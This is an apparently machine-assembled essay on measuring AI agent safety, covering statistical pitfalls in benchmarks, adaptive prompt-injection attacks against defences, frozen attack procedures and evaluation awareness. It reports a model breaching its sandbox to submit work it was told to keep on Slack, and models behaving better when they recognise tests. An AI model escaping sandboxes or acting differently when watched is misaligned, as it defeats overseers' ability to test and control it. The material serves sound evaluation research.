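Claiming the 1.5% bound from the company's 200 clean runs would be pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence. Suppose 7% of the invoices in the population would fool the agent every time. About 5% of random samples of 40 invoices would contain none of them, and running the same 40 another thousand times would not reveal the problem. The 1.5% bound would be right only if all the invoices were equally risky or each run used a new one.

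*Labels Are Not Endpoints* describes an extreme case, an experiment whose 10,200 rows of results came from only 180 distinct requests to four models. Each request appeared between 11 and 162 times, and the repeats matched in output, verdict and behaviour because the models ran deterministically. Ignoring differences between models and between versions of the tool descriptions, the requests covered only 15 distinct tasks. If no row had contained a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would have been 0.03% counted by rows, 1.7% by requests and 18% by tasks.

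Repeated runs are more useful when the agent's behavior varies between runs, but they are less useful than new scenarios. Reddy and colleagues estimated a 95% interval for the effect of their gates by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs. With five runs per task, the interval was 4.0 to 21.2 points. When they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, it was 4.1 to 21.3 points. Tripling the number of runs did not narrow the interval because the 50 tasks were the same and most of the uncertainty came from differences between tasks.

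Statisticians call this clustering. If m runs of the same scenario have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The distribution of successes calculated above gives a factor of about 2.6 for the airline agent without gates, so its 250 runs provide about as much information as 96 independent ones. If runs of the same scenario were perfectly correlated, the factor would be m, and each scenario would count as a single run, no matter how often the team repeated it.

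Scenarios can form clusters too. If the 40 invoices came from eight attack templates with five variants each, and the variants always behaved alike, the upper bound would rise from 7.2% to 31%. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases aren't separate situations, because they reuse the same user requests and attacker instructions. In DUMA-Bench, the ASR rose from 26.9% to 41.1% when an active user took part, and Aleksandrov and colleagues tested the difference with a method that treats every run as independent. In one of the eight domains, phishing campaigns, the ASR rose from 2.2% to 61.5%. If the domains counted equally, phishing would account for about half of the overall increase. The increase is probably real for these tasks, but the number of runs makes it look more general than it is.

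### Comparing the arms scenario by scenario

Both arms of the invoice benchmark use the same 40 scenarios, so each scenario can serve as its own comparison.

| Scenarios (invented example) | Passed with the rule | Failed with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without the rule | 27 | 1 |
| Failed without the rule | 9 | 3 |

The 30 scenarios with the same result in both arms don't show a difference in either direction, so McNemar's test uses only the other ten. If the rule had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to have improved or worsened. The chance of at least nine of the ten improving would then be 11/1,024. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.021. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 36 of 40 with 28 of 40 would give p = 0.048.

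The rule raised the pass rate by 20 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 6 to 34. The result for unapproved payments is clearer, because nine scenarios improved and none got worse, which gives p = 0.004. The margin and randomisation tests described earlier check whether the order of the tools or another accident of the setup produced the difference, which McNemar's test doesn't do.

For the cautious model B, two scenarios improved and one worsened, so p = 1. Even if all three changed scenarios had improved, p would have been 0.25. The test therefore couldn't have detected an effect, and its result doesn't show that the rule is useless.

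These p-values assume that the company planned one comparison. If it tested 20 useless mitigations independently at the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If the payment rule had been the best of five mitigations, the threshold would be 1%, and the reduction in unapproved payments would still be significant but the improvement in the pass rate would not. Comparing several models, measures or subgroups creates the same problem, so the company should name its main comparison in advance and report all the others it made.

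Choosing scenarios after seeing the results can mislead readers even when no p-value is reported. In the main experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the gates raised success by 12.4 points over all 50 tasks, but by 30.0 points over eight tasks where the failures that the gates prevent were common. They rightly report the smaller number as their headline result.

### Three chances to pass

A hard gate gets harder to pass as the test gets longer. Suppose an agent violates the gate in 1% of runs, independently.

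| Length of the test | Passes on the first attempt | Passes at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 runs | 67% | 96% |
| 200 runs | 13% | 35% |

Developers can make a hard gate easier to pass by testing less or trying again, without making the agent any safer. To address this, they should fix the number of scenarios and runs in advance and publish the upper bound with the result, so that readers can see how demanding the test was. The report should also list every attempt, and a violation in any attempt should count against the version tested. If the developers change the agent after a failure, the new version needs new scenarios, as explained above.

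A metric can also include retries without making them obvious. Levy and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. By that rule, their best agent completed 20% of tasks within policy, but it completed only 5% within policy in all three attempts. They publish both figures, but the headline figure would give full credit for a task in which the agent broke a policy twice and then got it right. That might be acceptable for a draft that a person reviews, but not for a payment, because a later success doesn't bring the money back.

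### Runs without a verdict

Some runs will stay inconclusive even after the permitted retries for server errors. Suppose that in the invoice example, two of the 36 scenarios that passed with the rule had each lost a run this way. The team would then have 34 passes, 4 failures and 2 scenarios without a verdict. The manifest above drops such scenarios from both arms, which gives 34 of 38, or 89%. This keeps the comparison fair if the crashes were unrelated to the agent's behaviour, but a crash could be more likely when the agent does something unusual.

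Best-case and worst-case bounds show how much the result depends on that assumption. The pass rate is 90% if both missing scenarios count as passes and 85% if both count as failures. If the other arm has complete results, the rule's effect would lie between 15 and 20 points. McNemar's p-value could rise from 0.021 to as much as 0.15, so losing two scenarios would be enough to put the result in doubt. The team can report that it saw no gate violation, but not that the agent met the gate in all 40 scenarios.

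The bounds become very wide when many runs are missing. Of the 180 requests in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, only 96 produced output that the new grader could interpret, and 4 of those (4.2%) contained unauthorised behaviour. If the other 84 requests had all been harmless, the rate across all 180 would be 2.2%, and if all 84 had been harmful, it would be 49%. The paper makes no claim about an overall attack rate, which seems the only reasonable choice with such data.

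### When can two attack success rates be compared?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition, even if it had enough patients to produce narrow confidence intervals.

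Their paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, but its framework fits agents well. An ASR depends on what counts as success, which attacks the testers sample, the conditions they run them under, and how they combine several attempts. An attack that works 10% of the time has an ASR of 10% with one try and 65% with ten independent tries if one success is enough. Both figures are correct, but a table that reported the first for one agent and the second for another would make two equally safe agents look very different.

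More tries also give a judge model more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly reports success in 1% of harmless answers, 50 tries at an attack that never works would produce at least one "success" about 39% of the time. Comparing two arms of one benchmark, with the same scenarios, scorer and number of tries, avoids most of these problems. The drop from 9 to 0 in the invoice example is therefore more informative than a comparison of either number with another company's ASR.

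### What official guidance asks for

Governments have started to publish guidance on these points, though little of it concerns hard gates for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agent systems and has a part on analysing and reporting results. A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy over a wider population of similar ones, and Executive Gov reports that the two need different calculations. For example, "36 of these 40 scenarios" describes a fixed set, while "77% to 96% of scenarios like these" is an estimate for the wider population. NIST demonstrates its statistical models on 22 language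 models and three question-answering benchmarks, so they have yet to be tried on agents with few scenarios and many repeats.

The most specific recommendations are in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators state the metric and the rule for combining repeated runs, report uncertainty, and keep full logs with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk and average accuracy for typical performance, which supports reporting a gate beside a pass rate. It also describes fixing the plan before collecting data as best practice. It does not cover agent evaluations or adversarial testing, although it says many of its practices apply to agents too.

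Its rule of thumb of using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result would work badly for a hard gate. With 40 invoices, that would leave 8 to 12 for the reported result, and no failures among so few gives an upper bound of 22% to 31% on the failure rate. The document also warns that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. A team with a hard gate should first work out how many reported scenarios it needs.

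The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also points to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under an appendix to the code's chapter on safety and security, model evaluations must be shown to be reproducible and to have both internal and external validity. For the invoice benchmark, internal validity would mean that the rule, not a fault in the test, produced the difference, and external validity would mean that the result carries over to real invoices. An interval or a p-value can't establish either, so a report also needs the controls and scorer checks described earlier.

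### A completed report

The table below reports the invoice test in a form another team could check. All values are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals calculated by scenario.

| Item | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with all five runs correct | 28 of 40, 70% (55–82%) | 36 of 40, 90% (77–96%) |
| Scenarios with an unapproved payment | 9 of 40, 22.5% (12–38%) | 0 of 40 (one-sided upper bound 7.2%) |
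| Hard gate | Not met | Met: no violation in 202 runs started, counting the 2 that were repeated |
| Scenarios left unfinished by the agent | 3 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Scenarios with a legitimate payment refused by the rule | Not applicable | 1 of 40 (0.4–13%) |
| Runs repeated after a server error | 3, none with a payment | 2, none with a payment |
| Runs still inconclusive | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

| Item | Both arms |
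|---|---|
| Main comparison, chosen in advance | Scenario pass rate: +20 points (roughly 6 to 34) |
| Changed scenarios | 9 improved, 1 worsened; exact McNemar p = 0.021 |
| Other comparisons made | Unapproved payments: 9 improved, 0 worsened; p = 0.004 |
| Attempts at the reported set | 1 |
| Version tested | Payment rule 1.0, manifest of 14 September 2026 |
| Origin of the scenarios | Written by the team, not a random sample of real invoices |

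The origin of the scenarios matters because the intervals and the upper bound assume random sampling. A summary should carry that condition with it.

| Overstated | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "Two hundred tests prove that the payment rule stops invoice fraud." | "With payment rule 1.0, the agent paid no unapproved account in 40 attack scenarios, each run five times. Without the rule, it did so in 9 of the same 40. If these were a random sample of similar attacks, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 7.2% of such scenarios would lead to an unapproved payment within five runs." |

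## Does a fixed test hold up against attackers who adapt?

The 7.2% upper bound in the invented invoice report holds only if future attacks resemble the 40 in the test. An attacker whose emails stop producing payments will try different ones, while the frozen scenarios don't change. But if a team let the attacks vary, it couldn't tell whether a different result came from the agent or from the attacks.

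A fixed set of attacks is useful for several purposes. If an update to the payment rule breaks something that used to work, rerunning the same 40 scenarios will probably reveal it. Comparing two arms scenario by scenario requires the same scenarios in both, and another team can repeat a test only if it has the attacks. However, the results don't measure how hard it would be for someone who wants the money to find a new attack that works.

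### Attacks rewritten for each defence

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks and simulated tools of AgentDojo but replaces its fixed attack text with an adaptive attack, one that changes in response to the defence. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, starts from known attack texts and writes a new one. The harness puts the text into something the agent reads, such as a bill, and runs the agent on the user tasks that involve that document. Gemini receives only the number of those attacks that succeeded, and uses it to write the next version. It has no access to the agent's weights, the agent's reasoning or the defence. After six rounds, the harness keeps the best new text.

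The test covered ten defences and five models on 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. Prompt defences add instructions or markers, filters delete suspicious text before the agent reads it, and system defences restrict which tool calls can go ahead.

| Defence | Type | User tasks completed, no attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
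|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | System | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | System | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
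| DRIFT | System | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | System | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Against the fixed attack, PIGuard ties with CaMeL as the safest defence. Against the adaptive attack it comes sixth, behind Progent and ROPE, which both did worse than PIGuard against the fixed attack. A company choosing a defence from the fixed results could therefore pick the wrong one. Three-quarters of the successful attacks on PIGuard came from the banking suite, where the adaptive attack worked in 56% of cases with PIGuard and 67% without it.

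But GPT-4o-mini is the extreme case. On the other four models, the adaptive attack success rate (ASR) with PIGuard ranged from 0.8% to 10.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack even without a defence, so its results are weak evidence of how well any of the ten defences works.

Some of the adaptive rates in the table are lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues required the final text to be new, so the search couldn't return the original even when it worked better. A real attacker could use either text, and would succeed in at least 58.6% of cases without a defence and in 28.0% with PIGuard. By that comparison, the filter lowers the ASR by at least 30 points, about half the reduction measured with the fixed attack.

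The results are single measurements without confidence intervals. Ma and colleagues say that they never present small differences as findings, but one of their examples is an adaptive attack that more than doubled the ASR against DRIFT on Claude Haiku 4.5. The ASR rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, or from one case to six. Four members of the team also developed ROPE, so an independent test of that defence would be useful.

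The filters probably failed because they look for text that reads like a command, and an attack can also read like ordinary data. ROPE and CaMeL rely on checking where an account number came from, and rewording an attack can't get past that check. It can't get past the invoice agent's payment rule either.

A fixed test set can help show whether a guard depends on superficial features. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) takes 64 steps from AgentDojo, half safe and half unsafe, and makes paired edits to each. One edit changes the tag around the benchmark's planted text but not the text itself, so a guard that changes its verdict was relying on the tag. The steps and edits were fixed before any guard was run on the edited versions. However, the paper warns that the selection was made after earlier guard outputs had been examined, so "frozen" here doesn't mean preregistered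 or representative.

How much a defence reduces task success can also depend on the benchmark. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's task success by only 3.5 points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it cut task success from 46.7% to 6.7%.

### Requests that leave decisions to outside text

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user's requests by how much the agent has to find out from the material it reads. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything. A request to pay the bill in a file specifies the action, but the agent has to get the amount and the recipient from the file. If the request is to do everything on an online to-do list, the agent has to get even the actions from the list.

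| What the request leaves to outside text (GPT-4o-mini) | Attack cases | ASR, no defence, fixed attack | ASR, PIGuard, adaptive attack | ASR, ProtectAI, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 43.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% |
| Details | 238 | 63.9% | 31.1% | 18.5% |
| The action itself | 24 | 87.5% | 54.2% | 45.8% |

The last row is weak evidence because its 24 cases come from only four user tasks, three of them in the Slack suite. The travel suite has no such tasks and the Slack suite has none that are fully specified, so part of the pattern could reflect differences between the suites. AgentDyn has 114 cases in which the action is open. Without a defence, fully specified requests were again the safest there for both models tested, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when only the details were open than when the whole action was. One AgentDyn suite, on everyday tasks, showed no such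 order.

Precise requests therefore probably make attacks harder, but it is less clear how much each further step of delegation helps attackers. System defences mostly kept the attack success rate low for all three kinds of request. The invoice agent belongs in the middle row because it has to read the account number from the invoice. A benchmark of mostly fully specified requests would overstate how safe a filter would be for this company.

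### How hard did the attacker try?

The attack success rate (ASR) of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's budget, model, method and feedback. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by the PIGuard filter, the ASR was 26.0% after two rounds of rewriting, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Replacing Gemini as the attacker with two different DeepSeek models gave 26.2% and 24.9%. The best of four earlier adaptive methods reached 18.1% with the same number of agent runs. Telling the attacker why each text had failed, along with the filter's internal scores, lowered the ASR to 23.4%. With this feedback, Gemini wrote texts that got past the filter but were worse at persuading the agent.

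Testing only the weakest of these attacks would have made the defence look safer. The result is best read as a lower bound on the damage attackers can do, since one with more time or a better method could do more.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, appeared in October 2025 and was a much stronger test. According to Ma and colleagues, it gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and ample computing power, and they beat most of the prompt and filter defences in more than 90% of cases. Some attacks drew on advice from human experts. This is good evidence that a determined enough attacker can break those defences. The test is harder to use as a benchmark, because another team can't repeat the experts' contribution and it didn't include system defences such as CaMeL.

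Ma and colleagues cite 2020 research on image classifiers that broke thirteen defences, even though their developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Developers may stop looking when their own attacks fail, so an attempt by an outside team is more informative.

### The same problem without an attacker

Test results can become too optimistic even when nobody is trying to defeat the system. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task, such as writing a privacy policy. They took correct work, damaged it so that it was certainly wrong, and counted how often a check still accepted it. Their tests exposed 47 faults in the checks. After the repairs, the checks accepted none of the 171 damaged files in the main test set.

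Those files had lost all their content and were empty, held only spaces, or contained filler. Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the checks and tried a new family of faults, in which files kept their structure without the substance, such as a document with headings and no text. The checks accepted 14 of 60 such files (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

| | Original family of faults | New family, checks frozen |
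|---|---|---|
| Damaged files tested | 171 | 60 |
| Damaged files accepted | 0 | 14 |
| 95% interval for the rate | up to 2.2% | 14.4–35.4% |

The two intervals don't overlap. The first accounted for the sampling error from having only 171 files, but it applied only if other faults were like the ones tested. The 23.3% isn't the checks' true error rate either, since a third family could give a different rate.

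The raw count was 21 of 67, or 31%. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked all 21 accepted files and removed seven that were not actually wrong. For example, one requirement was that no test contain a fixed delay, and deleting the content had also deleted the delays, so the requirement was met. Removing such cases is reasonable, but they decided to do it after the results were in, so it helps that the paper gives both counts.

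Three of the 14 were avoidable. An earlier repair had made one check look for text under each heading, but nobody applied it to three similar checks with the same weakness. The original test set couldn't reveal this because its faults removed the headings as well as the text.

He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, found a related problem with a control for agents that manage computer infrastructure. Before an agent can make a change, such as promoting a backup database, the control checks whether independent measurements support it. After freezing the code, He and Yu wrote 36 new test cases in four areas their earlier cases hadn't covered. Five deliberately broke the control's assumptions. Among the other 31, the control allowed one unsafe action because it had combined measurements taken before and after the system changed. In another case, it allowed a change although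 the temporary fault that justified it had already cleared.

After He and Yu repaired the first fault, the control allowed no unsafe actions in the 31 cases. They count that result only as a regression test, because the failure had told them what to repair. To test the repair, they froze the code again and wrote 12 cases in a fifth area, several aimed at the same kind of fault. The control made no mistakes on these. Even a random sample of 12 cases with no unsafe actions would be compatible with an unsafe-action rate of up to 22%, and He and Yu wrote and labelled all the cases themselves.

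In a later set of 12 cases, a live language model proposed the actions. The control again allowed nothing unsafe, but only two of the four useful actions went ahead on the first run. When He and Yu repeated the set 20 times, 60 of 80 useful actions went ahead. Each new set was most informative on its first use, so a team that expects to make several repairs should plan for several sets.

### Private sets and repeated tuning

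A private test set helps keep developers from tuning their system to the test, deliberately or not. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests how well coding agents build other agents. In one extreme case, a delivered agent recognised requests by phrases from the two development examples. It failed all six held-out requests, five of them within a hundredth of a second. In another case, the version with the best development score averaged 40.6 on held-out tasks, while the unmodified starting version averaged 55.8.

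Neither of these was a safety test, but someone tuning a guard could take the same shortcuts. A filter could learn to recognise the 40 attack emails in the invoice benchmark and block nothing else.

Even a private test set leaks information each time developers see a score, because they can keep the changes that raise it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves agents automatically and limits this leak. The system splits the cases once, hides the held-out ones from the models that make the changes, and reveals only the overall pass rate after each round. In the largest experiment, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is a net two cases, which chance could easily produce, although the paper describes the similarity between the two gains as unlikely to be a coincidence. Its claims about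 the other held-out sets, which have four to eight cases, are rightly more cautious.

A lower score on a new set doesn't prove that developers overfitted the old one. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, five of six systems did worse on the final test than on a validation set that the developers had used repeatedly. The main agent fell by 20 points, but a larger model with a simple prompt fell by 17.5, so the final questions may just have been harder. Running an untuned system on both sets would help separate overfitting from a difference in difficulty.

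A test can also leak through training data. Once attack texts are public, a model's developer may train on them deliberately or collect them by accident with other web pages. The model may then resist those texts without being better at resisting attacks in general. Leakage could explain why PIGuard stopped every fixed AgentDojo attack on all five models but missed some rewritten ones. The filter could also have learnt the general style of such attacks from other sources. A private set of attacks, written in the same style and at the same time as the public set, would provide stronger evidence. If newer models did much better on the public set than on the private one, and older models did not, leakage would be a likely reason.

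Information can also leak through the test software. In an early replay, He and Yu listed only the measurements that existed in each case as options for the agent to request, so the agent could use the list as a clue to where the answers were. When they offered a general list instead, the number of requests rose from 43 to 108. The safety results didn't change, but the earlier count had made the system look more efficient than it was.

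### Freezing the attacker as well

A team can keep an adaptive test repeatable by freezing the way it produces attacks. For the invoice benchmark, it could add these lines to the manifest (all values are invented):

```
attacker:    example-attacker-2026-08-01; prompts hash 6a0f...
start:       the frozen attack text of each scenario
feedback:    whether the agent paid the attacker, nothing else
budget:      6 new texts per scenario, 1 run each, in both arms
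stop:        after the sixth text, whatever the results
selection:   the last text that worked; if none did, the frozen text
final test:  5 new runs with the selected text
archive:     every text, verdict and trace
```

The attacker gets the same budget in both arms, because an attack developed only against the payment rule might be poorly suited to the agent without it. The new runs at the end correct for luck in the search, because with six tries a text that rarely works can still succeed once. The hard gate should still cover the search runs, since a payment to an attacker is a violation whenever it happens. This design takes 440 runs per arm instead of 200.

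Another team that repeats the procedure would probably get different attack texts, so it should compare success rates rather than individual attacks. With the archived texts, it can repeat the final test exactly. Those texts also make a good regression set for the defence they were written against, but for any other defence they are a fixed attack, because nobody adapted them to it.

A report should list fixed and adaptive results on separate lines. PIGuard's 0.0% and 28.0% average to 14%, which describes neither attacker. The adaptive line should also include the attacker's budget, for the same reason that an ASR should include the number of tries.

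A benchmark that changes over time needs version numbers. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, freezes a held-out set of 68 tasks, 17 of them on safety, using a task list, file hashes and a fixed bundle of checking programs. Its records separate later repairs to those programs from changes in a model's performance, so that a higher score caused by a repair isn't mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

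Evaluators should also run old systems on each new version of the benchmark. Suppose payment rule 1.0 passed 36 of 40 invoices on version 1 of the invented benchmark, and rule 1.1 passes 34 of 40 on version 2. If rule 1.0 passes only 30 on version 2, the invoices got harder and rule 1.1 is probably an improvement despite its lower score.

New versions of a benchmark can add attacks that the old version couldn't represent. In *AutoDojo*, the attacker could rewrite the text but couldn't change the attack's goal or where the text appeared. Rewriting the text wouldn't show whether a fraudster could make the invoice agent overpay an approved supplier, because the benchmark checks only for payments to unapproved accounts.

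Fixed tests can also miss attacks that build up over several sessions, for example through an agent's long-term memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for such attacks. Chu classified the papers alone, and another reader might have counted ASB's attacks on memory. The invoice benchmark does have this gap, because it resets the agent's state before every run. It would miss an email that changed what the agent remembers about a supplier and so caused a wrong payment a month later.

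## What does a pass show about a deployed agent?

Suppose the company in the invented invoice example has frozen its test, checked its scorer, compared the agent with and without the payment rule, and let an attacker adapt. With the rule on, the agent still never paid an unapproved account. Someone must then decide whether the agent may pay real invoices. The result could support several claims, but the stronger ones depend on premises the benchmark doesn't test.

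| Claim (invented example) | What else must be true | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The rule refused payments to unlisted accounts in these test calls | The company runs the same code that it tested | Tests of the rule alone; a hash of its code |
| With the rule, the agent paid no unapproved account in these 40 scenarios | The scorer would have recorded such a payment | Known-answer scripts; tests of the tools |
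| The rule lowered the number of scenarios with an unapproved payment | The arms differed only in the rule | An arm without the rule; a check on tool order |
| The rule would do the same on similar invoices | The 40 scenarios resemble those invoices, and the agent doesn't behave differently in a test | Randomly sampled invoices; new attacks; checks for test recognition |
| The deployed agent is safe | The test covers every serious harm, nothing important has changed since, and the remaining risk is acceptable | Monitoring; payment limits; staged release; an agreed level of risk |

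The claims get stronger down the table, but a stronger claim can be true even when a weaker one is false. For example, an agent that uses the cautious model B could be safe even though the rule made no difference to it.

### A control can meet its specification and miss the attack

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes software that manages the configuration files of coding agents. To test it, Madatha altered 10 files after recording their hashes, gave 15 agent definitions tools above their permission level, and wrote 20 commands and file paths that a blocklist should stop. The software caught all 45 violations. Madatha writes that these results carry "no information about field effectiveness", because they only confirm that hand-written detectors match inputs built to trigger them.

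Another part of the same software shows how large the gap can be. It compares the words in an agent's prompt with an approved version by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in either. It gives a warning if the result is below 0.80. If the approved prompt has 100 distinct words, an attacker could add 25 new ones and still score exactly 0.80. An instruction to skip a security check needs far fewer. Madatha chose this measure partly because attackers tend to add a few critical words, but also calculates that small additions go unflagged and concludes that the detector suits larger changes. The detector could therefore pass every test of its specification and miss a typical attack. (The software also compares hashes when it installs a file, which would reveal even a one-word change.)

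The software also translates each agent's permissions into the formats of seven coding tools. All 237 definitions translated without errors, but Madatha notes that four of the tools do little or nothing to enforce the permissions.

*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) similarly limits its claims about a companion chatbot. Its evidence is a synthetic benchmark and a month-long pilot with two people, one of whom was Verì, and it explicitly makes no claim of deployment safety. None of the problems on the pilot's checklist, which included emotional dependency and medical advice, came up. But nobody tried to provoke them, so the pilot didn't test the safeguards against them. Some of the chatbot's live message routes also didn't yet pass through the layer that was supposed to control them.

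### Forty invoices that somebody wrote

Testers write the scenarios they can think of and prefer ones with a clear correct answer, but real work is less clearly defined. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) points out that a coding benchmark usually starts with a well-formed task and ends when the tests pass. A company starts earlier, with incomplete requirements, and still has to review, deploy and maintain the result. Bhati also cites a dataset of 6,000 real coding-agent sessions in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns. The invoice benchmark includes no such pushback from users.

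The mix of cases matters too. If a share w of real invoices belongs to each kind, and the agent fails on that kind at a rate r, its overall failure rate is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Every invoice in the benchmark contains an attack, but suppose that only 5 of the 5,000 invoices the company receives each month do. Without the rule, the agent paid an attacker at least once in 22.5% of scenarios, so the rule would prevent about one theft a month at most. The rule also refused one legitimate payment in 40 because of spaces in an account number. If real suppliers write account numbers that way equally often, it would block about 125 legitimate payments a month. The company's staff would then spend far more time on false refusals than on thefts, even though the false refusal looks like a minor flaw in the benchmark table.

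A company that knows its own mix of invoices can reweight the results like this, but reweighting can't account for a kind of invoice that the benchmark leaves out. The company could also draw last year's invoices at random, remove the private details and plant attacks in some of them. The ordinary invoices in the test would then be representative, but the attacks would still come from the testers or from past fraud, and future attackers can adapt.

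### What changes after release

The company tested one combination of model, tools and permissions, and each of these can change within weeks. Suppose a manager lets the agent add new suppliers to the approved list. The payment rule still works as specified, but an attacker can now persuade the agent to approve an account first and pay it afterwards. A new tool for issuing refunds could let money out by a route the rule doesn't cover. Users' behavior can change as well. Staff who have overridden a hundred false refusals may override the next one without reading it.

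Tasks also tend to get longer. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each tool call, independently, the chance of at least one violation is 3% over 30 calls and 95% over 3,000. The invented manifest stops every run after 30 calls, so it wouldn't reveal the higher risk. Even the 95% figure may be too low, because it assumes that the risk per call stays the same, and OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

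That finding comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. In one case, it was competing in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, but the contest rules asked for a submission on GitHub, which the sandbox should have blocked. The model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability in the sandbox, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at that step. A test with the invoice benchmark's limit of 10 minutes per run would have ended before the model found the vulnerability.

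### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a pass may show only how it behaves in tests. Suppose an agent without the payment rule pays the attacker in 20% of the scenarios it takes for real work, and never in those it recognises as tests. The benchmark would give an attack success rate of 10% if the agent recognises half the scenarios, and 0% if it recognises all of them. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would make these figures more precise but would not bring them closer to 20%.

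Code enforces the rule by comparing the account numbers, regardless of what the model believes. But the model's beliefs could still affect everything it decides before the payment call, such as whether to look for a way around the rule.

Testers can count how often a model mentions being tested, or they can ask it afterwards. The two methods can give opposite results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made on two successive Anthropic models.

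| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who counted only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. But the question asked afterwards may give the model an idea it didn't have while working.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to tell which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The mix of transcripts probably explains some of this. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts were chats, compared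 with 56% of the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test would score 0.60. The results still show a clear ability to tell tests from real use, but not how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

Training can increase how often models mention being tested. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

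Evidence is mixed on how awareness of being tested affects an agent's behaviour. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to make it less likely to mention testing, the model took more misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work in which adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. But in another study they cite, such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In other work, the direction of the effect varied between models. Awareness could also make an agent look worse than it is, if the agent takes risks because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. So a team has no general correction to apply to a benchmark score.

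A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so, and it would help to be able to detect this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activations to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in all six models studied. But a classifier might do this by picking up the style of the prompts, even if the model had not concluded anything about being tested.

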